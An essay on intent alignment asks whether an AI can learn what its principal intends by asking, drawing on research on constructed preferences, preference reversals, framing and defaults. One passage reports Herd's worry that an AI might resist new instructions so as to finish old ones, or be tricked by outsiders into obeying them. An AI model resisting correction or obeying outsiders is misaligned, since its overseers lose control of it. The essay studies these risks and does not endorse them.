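# Can an AI ask its principal what they intend? Unformed and constructed intentions

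## What does the claim that an AI can simply ask its principal assume?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. Researchers disagree about whose wants should count. Some aim at value alignment, in which an AI acts on good or widely shared human values, whoever instructs it. Others aim at intent alignment, in which an AI tries to do what its principal wants. The principal is the person or body on whose behalf the AI acts and whose instructions it follows.

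One argument for intent alignment is that an AI unsure what its principal wants can ask them, whereas it cannot ask humanity. This assumes that the principal already has an intention when the AI asks. Psychologists who study choice have found that people often work out what they want while they are answering, so a question may sometimes produce the intention that the AI was trying to discover.

Commercial developers already use the term "principal". *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, defines principals as the parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. These are Anthropic, the businesses and developers who build products on Claude, and the users of those products. Anthropic distinguishes them from people whose interests Claude should only take into account, such as the other side in a negotiation.

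### What intent alignment asks for

The definition of intent alignment comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he called an AI, A, aligned with its operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." He compared A to a human assistant who is doing their best. Such an assistant may misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect and still count as aligned, because the definition concerns motive, not knowledge or skill. If A goes out to buy apples because it believes H likes them, when H in fact prefers oranges, A has made a mistake but is still aligned, because it was trying to do what H wants. Christiano gave the same definition under the name "intent alignment" in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021).

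Christiano expected an aligned AI to decide whether to ask about apples and oranges by considering how much the choice matters to H, how confident it already is, and how annoying the question would be. In this example, H prefers oranges all along, so the question has an answer before the AI asks it. Christiano did not claim that this is always so. He wrote that the phrase "what H wants" is even more problematic than "trying", and that making sense of it is part of the alignment problem. In the discussion under the post, he added that by "want" he meant an idealization that is hard to define. His definition therefore sets an aim for the AI but does not settle whether a principal's answer to a question reveals that aim.

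### A meeting to book

A manager tells an AI assistant to book a place for a two-day team meeting next month. She doesn't say which town, how much to spend, whether the team will stay overnight, or whether the evening between the two days should be free. The assistant can't book anything without settling some of these points, so it has to ask or guess.

Everyday talk of "what she wants" tends to blur preferences, values and intentions, and what the AI might learn by asking depends on the difference. A preference is a ranking of options, as when the manager likes the hotel by the station better than the converted farmhouse. A value is a general concern, such as fairness to colleagues with small children or care with the company's money, that bears on the choice without picking out a venue. An intention is a commitment to act. The manager intends to hold this meeting and has stopped deliberating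 about whether to.

The manager can have a preference without a matching intention, or the reverse. She may prefer the farmhouse to every hotel on the list but not intend to book it, because it costs too much. She may also intend to hold the meeting but have no ranking of venues, because she hasn't looked at any. Standard economic theory rules out this second case. As the psychologist Paul Slovic points out in *The Construction of Preference*, economists assume that rational people have complete preferences, meaning that of any two options, they prefer one or are indifferent. Taken literally, this means the manager already ranks every pair of venues in the country, including those she has never heard of, and the assistant only has to find out her ranking. A similar assumption about intentions is implausible, because a person can commit firmly to an end without committing to most of the means.

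### The case for asking and checking

Seth Herd, who built neural network models of human thought for about two decades before turning to alignment, argues for an AI that relies on its principal's answers. He is writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. He expects its first developers to train it mainly to follow instructions, and he thinks this is safer as a first attempt than training it to act on human values.

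In a May 2024 essay, Herd called the approach "do what I mean and check". The AI works out what the principal meant by an instruction, confirms its reading when there is doubt or the stakes are high, and then acts. Herd's model is a good employee. When the boss first asks for a certain report, this employee repeats back which report it is, where the figures will come from and when it will be ready. An employee told to open a European division consults the boss before committing the firm to a plan, since every plan opens some opportunities and closes others. Even an employee who is quite sure that the boss deep down wants a holiday asks before clearing the boss's calendar for a month. The boss would probably dislike having someone else make that decision, even if it matched what the boss wanted deep down.

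This approach is attractive because mistakes are recoverable. Developers do not have to write down human values precisely enough to last. The AI can start with an approximate grasp of instructions, because the principal can correct it, ask about its reasoning, or tell it to stop. One commenter objected that intent is among the most complex notions, and that people have argued about it for as long as civilization has existed. Herd agreed that "true" intent is very hard to understand, but replied that his approach does not need it. "The human gets to decide what their intent is," he wrote. In his view, the machine only has to understand what the human meant, which the human can clarify in conversation.

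Herd has since become less confident that the approach will be easy. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), he still thought it was probably easier than value alignment, and he thought developers were more likely to try it than he had before. The problems he lists include an AI that resists new instructions because they would stop it from completing the old ones, outsiders who trick the system into obeying them, and very powerful AI spreading among many human masters. He describes the target as "what this specific human says they want right now", and worries that what they want may be foolish or malicious. He does not list the possibility that the human may not yet want anything in particular.

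*Intent alignment seems incoherent* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, raised a similar point a few months later. It starts from the claim that people and institutions have no coherent, unified intent for an AI to align with. The critic argues that asking does not solve this problem, because the reply comes in ordinary language and introduces new ambiguities. The AI must then ask again or use its own judgement, and at some point it must stop asking. The critic concludes that intent alignment either breaks down or becomes coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought further.

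Herd partly conceded the point in his reply. He called long-term intent alignment "pretty much incoherent", since people have few long-term intentions, and accepted that an AI might follow intent only where someone has actually formed an intention. He still defended short-term intent, which he described as following instructions the way the person intended them.

The worry about endless clarification seems overstated for small tasks. Four or five questions are enough to book a venue, and human assistants manage to stop asking. But considering only short-term tasks does not remove the deeper difficulty. Even for next month's meeting, where the manager means what she said and the assistant understands it fully, there may be no fact about whether she intends the team to stay overnight.

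Ambiguity is different from omission. Anthropic tells Claude to ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity". If the manager had asked for a venue in Cambridge, the assistant might have wondered whether she meant the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. She would have had one in mind and could have said which. But she never considered the overnight stay, so her instruction does not have two readings on that point.

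### Three assumptions in "just ask"

The advice to just ask takes three things for granted:

1. An intention exists. The principal has settled the matter before the question comes.
2. The principal can report it. They know what they have settled and can put it into words accurately enough for the AI to act on.
3. Asking leaves it unchanged. What the principal intends after the question is what they intended before it.

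Any one of these assumptions can fail while the others hold. The existence assumption fails for the overnight stay if the manager has not thought about it. The reporting assumption fails if she is set on a place with the feel of last year's venue but cannot say where that feel came from, and answers "somewhere quiet" when it came from everyone eating at one table. Anthropic makes some allowance for this kind of failure by asking Claude to attend to "background desiderata", standards that a response should meet although the user might not mention them even if asked about their goals. Its example is a programmer who would not want Claude to switch to another programming language.

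The remaining assumption fails when the question changes what the principal intends. Suppose the manager had firmly pictured a rented room in town, with everyone going home at night. The assistant asks whether she would prefer a hotel by the lake or one near the station. Both options involve staying overnight, and by the time she has compared them, she intends to do so. Her answer accurately reports what she intends now, but it is a poor guide to what she intended before the assistant asked.

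If the principal had no intention before the AI asked, there is nothing for the answer to report accurately. The question may still be well worth asking. A manager who has forgotten about the evening will usually be glad of the reminder, and her reply gives the assistant something to act on. But she makes that decision during the conversation, and the assistant chose the moment, the wording and the options.

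This matters for Herd's argument because checking is supposed to catch the AI's errors by comparing its plan with the principal's intent. If the AI's question helped shape that intent, a match between plan and answer is weaker evidence that the plan was right. Herd's remark about who decides can be read in two ways. It may mean that the human has the last word on what they already intend, which assumes that an intention exists. Or it may mean that the human makes up their mind when the AI asks. The second reading doesn't require a prior intention, but it does require some assurance that the AI's wording didn't determine the human's decision.

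### Three umpires

The psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler set out the possible views in 1990 with an old baseball story, which Slovic quotes at the start of his paper. A baseball umpire rules each pitch a ball or a strike. One umpire says he calls them as he sees them, another says he calls them as they are, and a third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them."

Tversky and Thaler use each umpire to represent a view of people's values and preferences. The umpire who calls pitches as he sees them represents the view that values exist, like body temperature, and that people perceive and report them as well as they can, perhaps with some bias. The one who calls them as they are represents the view that people know their preferences directly, as they know the multiplication table. The last umpire represents the view that people commonly construct their preferences during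 elicitation, which is any procedure for getting someone to express a preference, value or intention.

| What the principal's answer is like | Does something exist before the question? | Can the principal report it? | Does asking leave it unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A temperature reading | Yes | Roughly, with possible bias | Yes |
| An entry in the multiplication table | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An umpire's call that makes the pitch a strike | Often not | Nothing settled to report | No, the question helps to make it |

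An assistant should ask differently in each case. If the manager already knows what she intends, one clear question is enough. If she has a definite intention but reports it with some error, the assistant can ask in several ways and trust what the answers have in common, because errors in different directions tend to cancel out. This method is unreliable if she constructs her answers when asked, because different wordings may produce different answers, with no existing intention for their average to approach.

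Tversky and Thaler thought the last umpire's view best fitted the research they were reviewing, which was on preference reversals, where people choose one option but put a higher price on the other. Their claim is about what people commonly do, and Slovic likewise writes that preferences are "often" constructed, so people may still have an answer ready on some matters. The story is also about values and preferences. It would take separate arguments to show whether it applies to intentions, and whether the general values behind intentions escape the difficulty.

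## Why do people choose one option and put a higher price on the other?

A person can find out which of two parcels is heavier by putting them on opposite sides of a balance, or by weighing each one alone and comparing the readings. If the two methods disagree, the equipment is faulty. Economists expect the same agreement when they measure preferences. Under this principle, called procedure invariance, equivalent ways of asking should yield the same ordering of options. For example, a manager who would pick the farmhouse over the hotel should also put a higher price on the farmhouse.

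Psychologists have known since the early 1970s that people often favor one option when asked which they prefer and the other when asked how much each is worth to them. These preference reversals violate the principle, so an assistant could reach opposite conclusions about which venue she prefers depending on which question it asks. They are distinct from the effects of wording and order, which can change answers even when the method stays the same.

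### The casino bets

Slovic and the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein reported in 1968 that people attend to different features of a gamble depending on the task. The chances of winning and losing mattered most when people chose between gambles or rated how attractive they were, while the sums of money mattered most when they named a price. Lichtenstein and Slovic reasoned that they could therefore design pairs of bets in which a person would choose one and put a higher price on the other. Their experiments of 1971 confirmed this, and in 1973 they published a further study, run on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas.

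One typical pair from the casino, with each chip worth 25 cents, was:

- Safer bet: an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24 chips.
- Long shot: a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5 chips.

The two bets have the same expected value, meaning the average result over many plays:

- Safer bet: (11/12 × 12) − (1/12 × 24) = 11 − 2 = 9 chips.
- Long shot: (2/12 × 79) − (10/12 × 5) = (158 − 50)/12 = 9 chips.

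Each player first chose between two bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Players chose the two bets about equally often, but they put the higher price on the long shot about 88% of the time. Among those who had chosen the safer bet, the figure was 87%, so knowing which bet a player chose barely helped predict which one they would price higher.

This inconsistency can cost people money. Suppose a player prefers the safer bet but values it at 10 chips and the long shot at 14. An experimenter sells her the long shot for 14 chips, swaps it for the safer bet, which she prefers, and buys that back for 10. She has lost 4 chips without playing either bet, and the experimenter can start again. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed in 1971 that they could do this repeatedly to some people, who stuck to their answers.

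### Attempts to make the reversal disappear

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that something in the psychologists' methods had produced the effect. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they reported experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed thirteen criticisms and possible artefacts, including the suspicion that participants behave oddly around psychologists. They offered special incentives, let participants say they were indifferent, checked whether people were naming high prices as a bargaining tactic, and had economists run the sessions. To their surprise, participants still reversed their preferences.

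In 1982, the economists Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel increased the face value of the payoffs and made one bet in each pair worth more on average than the other, but still found a substantial proportion of reversals. That same year, another economist, Reilly, put the money on the desk in front of each participant and increased the possible losses. He saw somewhat fewer reversals than Grether and Plott had, but the effect persisted. These replications are especially convincing because several of the people who ran them wanted the effect to go away.

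Participants in a 1986 experiment by Knez and Smith could trade the bets with one another, yet they still chose one bet and put a higher price on the other. Later experiments by Chu and Chu in 1990, and Cox and Grether in 1994, eliminated these reversals in markets that combined repetition, feedback and, as Slovic puts it, "harsh penalties for being inconsistent".

Repetition alone does not seem to be enough to prevent these reversals. Kim, Seligman and Kable (2012), in *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk*, had each of 24 participants make 100 choices and 100 bids, and paid them according to one randomly selected answer at the end. In the 40 pairs with matched expected values, participants chose the safer bet both times they saw the pair but bid more for the long shot in 37% of cases. They made the opposite reversal in less than 1% of cases. Nobody penalized them for inconsistency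 during the experiment.

The penalties in the market experiments may have taught people to report a preference they already had, which is roughly what Plott later proposed in his discovered preference hypothesis, or they may have pushed people to form a consistent one. The elimination of reversals does not by itself favour either interpretation. In practice, an AI assistant's principal usually answers without any such training. A manager booking one team meeting, for example, has not made a series of trial bookings and been fined for each inconsistent choice.

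### Inconsistent rankings or inconsistent methods?

A reversal could come from an inconsistency within a person's preferences or from a mismatch between choosing and pricing. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) worked out how to separate these explanations in *The causes of preference reversal*.

Let H be the safer, high-probability bet, L the low-probability long shot, and C(H) and C(L) the prices a person puts on them. In a reversal, the person chooses H over L, but C(L) is greater than C(H). If procedure invariance holds, each price is the exact sum that the person finds as good as the bet. The person's preferences then form a circle: C(H) is as good as H, H is better than L, L is as good as C(L), and C(L) is better than C(H) because it is more money. These circular preferences are intransitive. Anyone who reverses must therefore have intransitive preferences, violate procedure invariance,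 or both.

Tversky and colleagues' method was to add a sum of cash, X, that lay between the two prices. If someone priced H at 10 dollars and L at 14, X might be 12 dollars. They then asked participants to choose between X and each bet. According to the person's own prices, L should beat X, and X should beat H. The choices reveal which part of this breaks down:

| Choice between L and X | Choice between H and X | Diagnosis, given that the person chose H over L |
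|---|---|---|
| L | X | Intransitive preferences: H beats L, L beats X, X beats H |
| X | X | L overpriced: the person priced L above X but would rather have X |
| L | H | H underpriced: the person priced H below X but would rather have H |
| X | H | L overpriced and H underpriced |

Participants reversed their preferences at the usual rate, between 40% and 50%. Only 10% of the reversals were intransitive, and the other 90% violated procedure invariance. Overpricing of the long shot was by far the largest source, at nearly two thirds of the patterns. The small share of intransitive reversals counts against theories such as regret theory, which explain reversals by intransitive preferences. Bostic, Herrnstein and Luce supported this conclusion in the same year with a somewhat different method.

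"Overpriced" here means only that the price was higher than the person's choices implied. Tversky and colleagues did not assume that choices reveal the true preference and prices distort it. Someone who trusted prices more could say, from the same data, that people choose the long shot too rarely.

### Why the weights change

Tversky and colleagues attributed the overpricing to scale compatibility, the hypothesis that a feature of an option counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer. A price is a sum of money, so someone naming a price gives extra weight to the payoff. People do this because turning a probability into dollars takes an additional mental step, and because a question about money draws their attention to the payoff.

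If that is right, reversals should become rarer when the prizes are not money. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky tested this in 1990 with prizes such as a week's pass to all the cinemas in town or dinner for two at a good restaurant. Reversals fell from 41% for money bets to 24% for these prizes. This supports the hypothesis, but the remaining 24% suggests that matching units are only part of the explanation.

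The hypothesis also predicts reversals in choices without gambles, as long as one feature of the options is a sum of money. Tversky and colleagues asked people about delayed payments, such as $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. Participants chose the earlier payment 74% of the time but put a higher price on the later one 75% of the time. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference reversal in intertemporal decision making*, found a similar pattern with 98 students, and the opposite pattern when they tested losses. Students generally preferred to put losses off, and consistently chose the smaller, earlier loss in only 25% of pairs. But in 62% of pairs they bid less to avoid the earlier loss, as if they considered it less bad than the later one.

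Kim and colleagues recorded where their participants looked. When choosing, people looked at a bet's probability more often than at its amount, 4.3 times against 3.9. When bidding, they looked at the amount more often, 6.7 times against 6.1. These differences are small, and the experiment could not establish whether looking at a feature more often made people give it more weight or was a result of their giving it more weight.

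They also fitted a formula to each participant's answers. It values a bet that pays *a* dollars with probability *p* at *p* × *a*^α, where α sets how much the amount counts relative to the probability. The average α was 0.77 for choices and 1.03 for bids. This difference alone can reverse the ranking of two bets. For example, an 84% chance of $20 and a 24% chance of $70 are each worth $16.80 on average. With α at 0.77, the $20 bet scores 8.4 and the $70 bet 6.3. With α at 1.03, the $20 bet scores 18.4 and the $70 bet 19.1.

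Choosing may bring its own distortion. Slovic had people match pairs of options by filling in a value that made the two equally good, and later asked them to choose between the two. If the options had been equal, people should have picked each about as often. Instead they tended to pick the one that was better on the more important feature, for example the typist who did better work over the one who was faster. In 1988, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic named this the prominence effect, in which the more important feature gets more weight in choosing than in matching.

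In one of their examples, people compared two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Other participants filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen that programme. The researchers suggested that people making a choice look for a reason they can easily justify, such as "it saves more lives". People matching the two programmes have to work out how much money saving a life is worth.

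Irwin and colleagues found a similar reversal in 1993. People tended to choose cleaner air over a computer upgrade but put a higher price on the upgrade, and 41% of respondents did both. Slovic suggests that people can give nobler reasons for choosing cleaner air, while a computer makes them think of prices.

### A worked example with two venues

As an illustration with invented scores, suppose the manager's assistant has narrowed the search for a meeting place to two venues. Venue A is easy to reach but basic, and scores 9 for travel and 4 for facilities. Venue B is harder to reach but better equipped, and scores 4 for travel and 8 for facilities. Let *w*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the manager gives to travel, so that facilities get the remaining 1 − *w*. The totals are:

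- Venue A: 9*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4 + 5*w*.
- Venue B: 4*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 4*w*.

A's lead over B is therefore 9*w* − 4, and the answer flips when *w* is 4/9, or about 0.44.

If the assistant asks, "Which would you rather book?", the manager thinks of colleagues with long train journeys, gives travel a weight of 0.6, and picks A by 7 points to 5.6. If it asks, "How much would you pay for each?", she thinks about what the money buys, such as rooms and equipment, and gives travel a weight of only 0.3. B then wins by 6.8 to 5.5. She understands both questions and answers sincerely, and each venue's scores on the individual attributes stay the same, but the assistant will book A if it asks the first question and B if it asks the second.

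### Would a reminder or an adviser help?

The assistant might try to prevent this by keeping both venues in front of the manager while she prices them. López-Pérez and Spiegelman (2024), in *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals*, tested a similar idea with bets. They suspected that people reverse because they see both bets when choosing but usually price each one alone, having partly forgotten the other. In one version of their experiment, participants drew each bet on paper as it came up and wrote down their answers, so they had a record of the first bet in a pair when they priced the second.

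Participants reversed on 13.9% of pairs without the record and 19.4% with it, a statistically detectable increase. A distracting task in the middle of the questions, which should have made the other bet harder to remember, had no significant effect. The sample could reliably detect only differences of about 16 percentage points or more, so the experiment cannot rule out small effects. But it does not support the idea that having the alternative available makes people consistent.

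Reversals were also much rarer in this experiment than in the casino. When participants chose the safer bet, they put a higher price on the long shot only 27% of the time, compared with 87% in Las Vegas. Two thirds of participants never reversed, and 4% of participants made a quarter of all the reversals. The design differed from the casino study in several ways. For example, participants could say they were indifferent, and they finished with each pair of bets before moving on to the next. The results don't show which difference mattered, but they make it hard to claim that everyone reverses whenever they are asked to choose between bets and price them.

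People can also choose one option and put a higher price on the other when they decide for someone else. Neumann-Böhme, Lipman and colleagues (2021), in *Trust me; I know what I am doing*, asked 248 students of medicine and economics to imagine advising a terminally ill patient on treatment and a client on investments. In the treatment scenario, the "price" was a number of years in perfect health. When the students had to name the figure themselves, they reversed 57.5% of the time. The scenarios were hypothetical and the advisers were students, but the result gives no reason to think that delegates avoid the problem when they ask themselves what an option is worth to someone else.

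Changing the pricing method reduced reversals more than changing whose interests were at stake. In another part of the experiment, students saw a list of increasing guaranteed amounts and marked the point at which they would take the guaranteed amount over the risky option. This turns pricing into a series of choices, and the rate of reversals fell to 44.4%. Familiarity also seemed to reduce reversals. With the open question, economics students reversed 14.6 percentage points less often on investments than on medical treatments.

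An assistant could use such a list to get more consistent answers from its principal. But the list works partly by making the two methods more alike, and two similar questions may get the same answer because they share a bias. If both of the assistant's questions led the manager to think about train journeys, she would choose venue A each time, but her consistency would not show that she had favoured A before the assistant asked.

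### What a reversal proves

A reversal proves that the method of asking affects the answer, but the person may still have had a preference beforehand. This distinction matters for the argument that an AI can learn its principal's intentions by asking.

Whether people have one settled ranking depends on where in the process the change happens. Goldstein and Einhorn proposed in 1987 that people evaluate a gamble and then translate the evaluation into a response, and that reversals arise in the translation. If so, a person may have a settled ranking but misreport it when asked for a number, and the assistant would do best to find the method that distorts it least. If the weights change, as scale compatibility implies, the person evaluates the options differently in each task, and there is no single ranking behind both answers. Slovic argues that Goldstein and Einhorn's model can accommodate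 reversals but does not predict the range of compatibility effects that other researchers found. The eye movements also fit a change in weights, since people were already taking in different information before they answered. But Kim and colleagues point out that the explanations are compatible, and both kinds of change may contribute.

The economists Butler and Loomes suggest that people's preferences are real but imprecise. They argue that putting a value on a risky bet is difficult, and that the resulting imprecision may explain part of the pattern. López-Pérez and Spiegelman describe a version of this idea in which every bet has an interval of values. People are sure that they prefer any sum above the interval to the bet, and the bet to any sum below it, but for sums within the interval they find it hard to say which they prefer.

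For instance, the manager might be certain that she would pay £60 a head for the farmhouse and would not pay £100, but undecided about the prices in between. For the hotel by the station, she might be undecided about prices from £70 to £85. If the assistant insists on exact figures, she could say £90 for the farmhouse and £75 for the hotel, or £65 and £80. Both pairs are consistent with what she is certain of, but they rank the venues in opposite orders.

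Some evidence supports imprecision. Kim and colleagues' participants picked the same bet on both occasions only about 79% of the time, even though they were asked in the same way. Neumann-Böhme and colleagues also cite work by Pinto-Prades and others in which repeating the questions reduced reversals about health. But imprecision alone should produce errors in both directions, and reversals run overwhelmingly one way. A lopsided interval might explain this. The safer bet in the casino could never pay more than 12 chips, while the long shot could pay 79, so an unsure player had far more room to price the long shot too high. Imprecision and scale compatibility may also act together, with scale compatibility determining where in the interval a person's answer falls.

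If Butler and Loomes are right, the assistant can still learn by asking that £60 is acceptable and £100 is not, because the manager has settled those points. But it would be wrong to take "£80" as a report of an exact limit that she held all along. Within the interval, her answer settles something that was open before, much as it would if she had constructed the whole preference on the spot. On their account, the problem remains, but only for close decisions.

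Most of the experiments deliberately used bets with equal or nearly equal expected values, because a small change in weights can then reverse the order. Most people would take a two-in-three chance of €24 over a one-in-three chance of the same sum, however they were asked. In the venue example, the manager would pick A whether her weight on travel was 0.8 or 0.5. The high rates of reversal in the laboratory are therefore a poor estimate of how often an assistant's way of asking would change the outcome of an ordinary request. That depends on how often its principals choose between options that are almost equally good, which none of these experiments measured.

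## How far do wording, order and the options on offer move an answer?

The assistant could avoid the mismatch between choosing and pricing by always asking the manager to choose. Her choice may still depend on how it describes the venues, what it asked her just before, and which other venues are on the list. Psychologists have studied all three influences for decades. Since 2014, large replications have confirmed some of the classic effects, though often smaller than first reported, and failed to find others.

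### Lives saved and lives lost

In the best-known experiment on wording, the disease problem, Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would certainly save 200 people and a programme with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the certain programme, 400 people would die, and under the other there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. In the first group, 72% chose the certain programme, compared with 22% in the second.

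Tversky and Kahneman explained this by supposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life makes less difference as the total grows. The word "saved" tends to make people start from a world in which everyone dies, and "die" from one in which everyone lives. As a rough illustration, suppose that the subjective value of lives saved is the square root of their number, and that of lives lost is minus the square root. Saving 200 people for certain then scores 14.1, which is better than the gamble's score of a third of 24.5, or 8.2. When the same options are described in terms of deaths, 400 certain deaths score −20, which is worse than the gamble's score of two thirds of −24.5, or −16.3.

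Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, gave this problem to more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. They measured the effect as *d*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations (0.2 is usually called small and 0.8 large). It was 1.13 in the original experiment and 0.60 in theirs. The effect was statistically significant in 86% of the samples, so it is real but about half as large as the first experiment suggested.

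The political scientist Brian Gaines examined whether the framing effect would persist when people had spent months thinking about such choices. *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) reports a version about COVID-19 restrictions that 1,000 Americans answered in autumn 2020. Answers to the two wordings differed by only about 5 percentage points, which was not significant. However, Gaines compared his result with eleven others from the same year, and most were at least as large as the 2014 estimate, though none matched the original. In his own data, the gap was about 20 points among respondents who knew someone who had died of the disease. That subgroup was too small for a firm conclusion, but its result runs against the idea that personal involvement makes people less sensitive to wording.

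The effect also occurs outside unfamiliar policy questions. McNeil et al. (1982) found that surgery looked more attractive relative to radiation therapy when they described its results as a probability of living rather than dying.

Replications of other wording effects have had very different results. In 1941, Rugg found that 62% of Americans would not "allow" speeches against democracy, but only 46% would "forbid" them. Klein and colleagues found an effect three times as large. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, people are buying one cheap and one expensive item, and can save $5 on one of them by going to another branch 20 minutes away. Originally, 68% would make the trip if the saving was on the cheap item and 29% if it was on the expensive one. When Klein and many of the same colleagues repeated this with over 7,000 people in *Many Labs 2* (2018), the figures were 49% and 32%.

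*Many Labs 2* also retested a result that would matter to an assistant deciding whether to ask "Which venue shall I book?" or "Which shall I cross off?" In 1993, Shafir had described two parents in a custody case, one with stronger good and bad points than the other. When asked who should be awarded custody, 64% of people picked this more extreme parent. When asked who should be denied it, 55% picked the same parent. The two figures should add up to 100% if the wording makes no difference, but they came to 119%. In *Many Labs 2*, they were 45.5% and 47.6%, which add up to slightly less than 100%. The assistant therefore has little reason to expect that asking her to reject a venue will favour the less extreme one.

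### What the previous question does

In a 1997 Gallup poll, 76% of respondents called Al Gore honest and trustworthy when that question came first, but only 66% did when they had just answered the same question about Bill Clinton. Hyman and Sheatsley had reported a similar order effect in 1950. Americans were more willing to let communist reporters work in the United States if they had first said whether communist countries should admit American reporters. Presumably the earlier question reminded them that the rule should apply to both sides. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* replicated the effect, using North Korea as the other country in the American version. The effect was small, at 0.30, though larger than the original 0.16, and it reached significance in only about a third of the samples.

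A more famous order effect failed to replicate. In 1991, Schwarz, Strack and Mai asked 100 people how satisfied they were with their relationship and with their life as a whole. The two answers were much more closely correlated when the relationship question came first (0.67) than when it came second (0.32). The explanation was that people who had just thought about their relationship used it to judge their whole life. *Many Labs 2* repeated the test with 7,460 participants and found a small difference in the opposite direction, with correlations of 0.38 when the relationship question came first and 0.44 when it came second. At the sites where nothing preceded these two questions, as in the original study, the correlation was 0.41 in both orders.

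The most exact work on order uses probability rules from quantum mechanics, where measuring one property of a particle can disturb another, so the order of measurements matters. Some psychologists apply these rules to judgements, and the review *Quantum Cognition* explains that they do so "without any of the physics". In their models, answering a question changes a person's state of mind, and the next answer starts from that changed state.

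This leads to a prediction called the quantum question equality. Suppose one group answers question A and then question B, and another group answers them in reverse. The equality holds that:

P(yes to A, no to B) + P(no to A, yes to B) is the same in both groups.

In other words, order may change how many people say yes to each question, but the share who answer the two questions differently should stay constant. With invented percentages, the pattern could look like this:

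| Answers | A asked first | B asked first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 50 | 50 |
| Yes to A, no to B | 25 | 15 |
| No to A, yes to B | 5 | 15 |
| No to both | 20 | 20 |

Support for A falls from 75% to 65% when B is asked first, and support for B rises from 55% to 65%. Yet 30% of each group give different answers to the two questions.

In *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) tested the equality on 70 national surveys, each with 651 to 3,006 respondents, and two laboratory experiments. The data strongly supported it. Inside Science reported that the equality failed, as the team had predicted, in a survey with a third question between the other two. Wang told the outlet that her team does not claim the brain is a quantum computer.

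The result is impressive because the researchers derived the equality before they looked at the data. It is weaker evidence that people had no opinion until someone asked. People with settled opinions of both politicians might adjust their reported answers to make the comparison fair. The equality would hold for them too if these adjustments created a difference between a person's two answers as often as they removed one.

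### An extra venue on the list

In the earlier example, venue A scored 9 for travel and 4 for facilities, and venue B scored 4 and 8. Suppose the assistant now adds a third venue that scores 8 for travel and 3 for facilities. A scores one point higher on both features, so the third venue's total will be one point below A's however the manager weighs them. Nobody should book it, and adding it should make no difference to her choice between A and B.

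In experiments, adding such an option tends to draw people towards the one that beats it, here venue A. Huber and colleagues first reported this attraction effect, also called the decoy effect, in 1982. In 1989, Simonson described the related compromise effect, in which an option becomes more popular when a more extreme alternative puts it in the middle. If the assistant added a remote conference centre scoring 1 for travel and 10 for facilities, B would become the compromise and might gain support.

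Frederick, Lee and Baskin argued in 2014 that the decoy effect is much narrower than its fame suggests. They found it when options were described by numbers on two scales, but it usually disappeared when they used pictures or let people experience the products. Visiting three venues would probably protect the manager better than any warning about decoys. But an assistant is more likely to send her a table of prices, ratings and travel times, which is close to the format where the effect is most reliable.

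### When one option applies automatically

The assistant might also write, "I'll book the hotel by the lake unless you tell me otherwise." This makes the hotel the default, the option that takes effect if she does nothing. Madrian and Shea found in 2001 that employees were much more likely to take part in a pension plan when their employer enrolled them automatically. Johnson and Goldstein showed in 2003 that far more people count as organ donors in countries where they must opt out than where they must opt in.

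Such figures partly reflect inertia, since someone who never reads the form has not expressed a preference for donation. But Johnson and Goldstein still found an effect of the default when they held the effort of switching constant. Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled the experimental studies in 2019 and found that defaults had a sizeable effect on average, though it varied a great deal between studies. The effect was stronger where people took the default as a recommendation, or as something they already had.

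It is less certain how much of this would hold outside published studies. Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that steers people without removing any options. In a large 2022 meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues, nudges worked on average, and changes to the structure of a choice, such as defaults, were among the most effective. Later that year, Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data and argued that journals had published successes and left out failures, and that correcting for this left no evidence of an average effect. They accepted that some nudges might still work, because the results varied so much.

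Corrections of this kind depend on assumptions about which studies went unpublished, so they can't settle the matter alone. DellaVigna and Linos made a more direct comparison, also in 2022, and found that nudges run by government teams in the United States had smaller effects than those in academic journals. But the average for all nudges is a poor guide to any one of them, because interventions such as a reminder letter and automatic pension enrolment have little in common. The evidence that defaults can matter is much stronger than the evidence for an average effect.

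### The order of one's own thoughts

One explanation of these effects is query theory, which Johnson, Häubl and Keinan put forward in 2007. They suggest that people work out what something is worth by asking themselves questions one at a time, such as "Why would I keep this?" and then "Why would I rather have the money?" Each question brings reasons to mind, and recalling one set of reasons makes it harder to recall the other. The first question therefore produces more reasons and influences the answer more.

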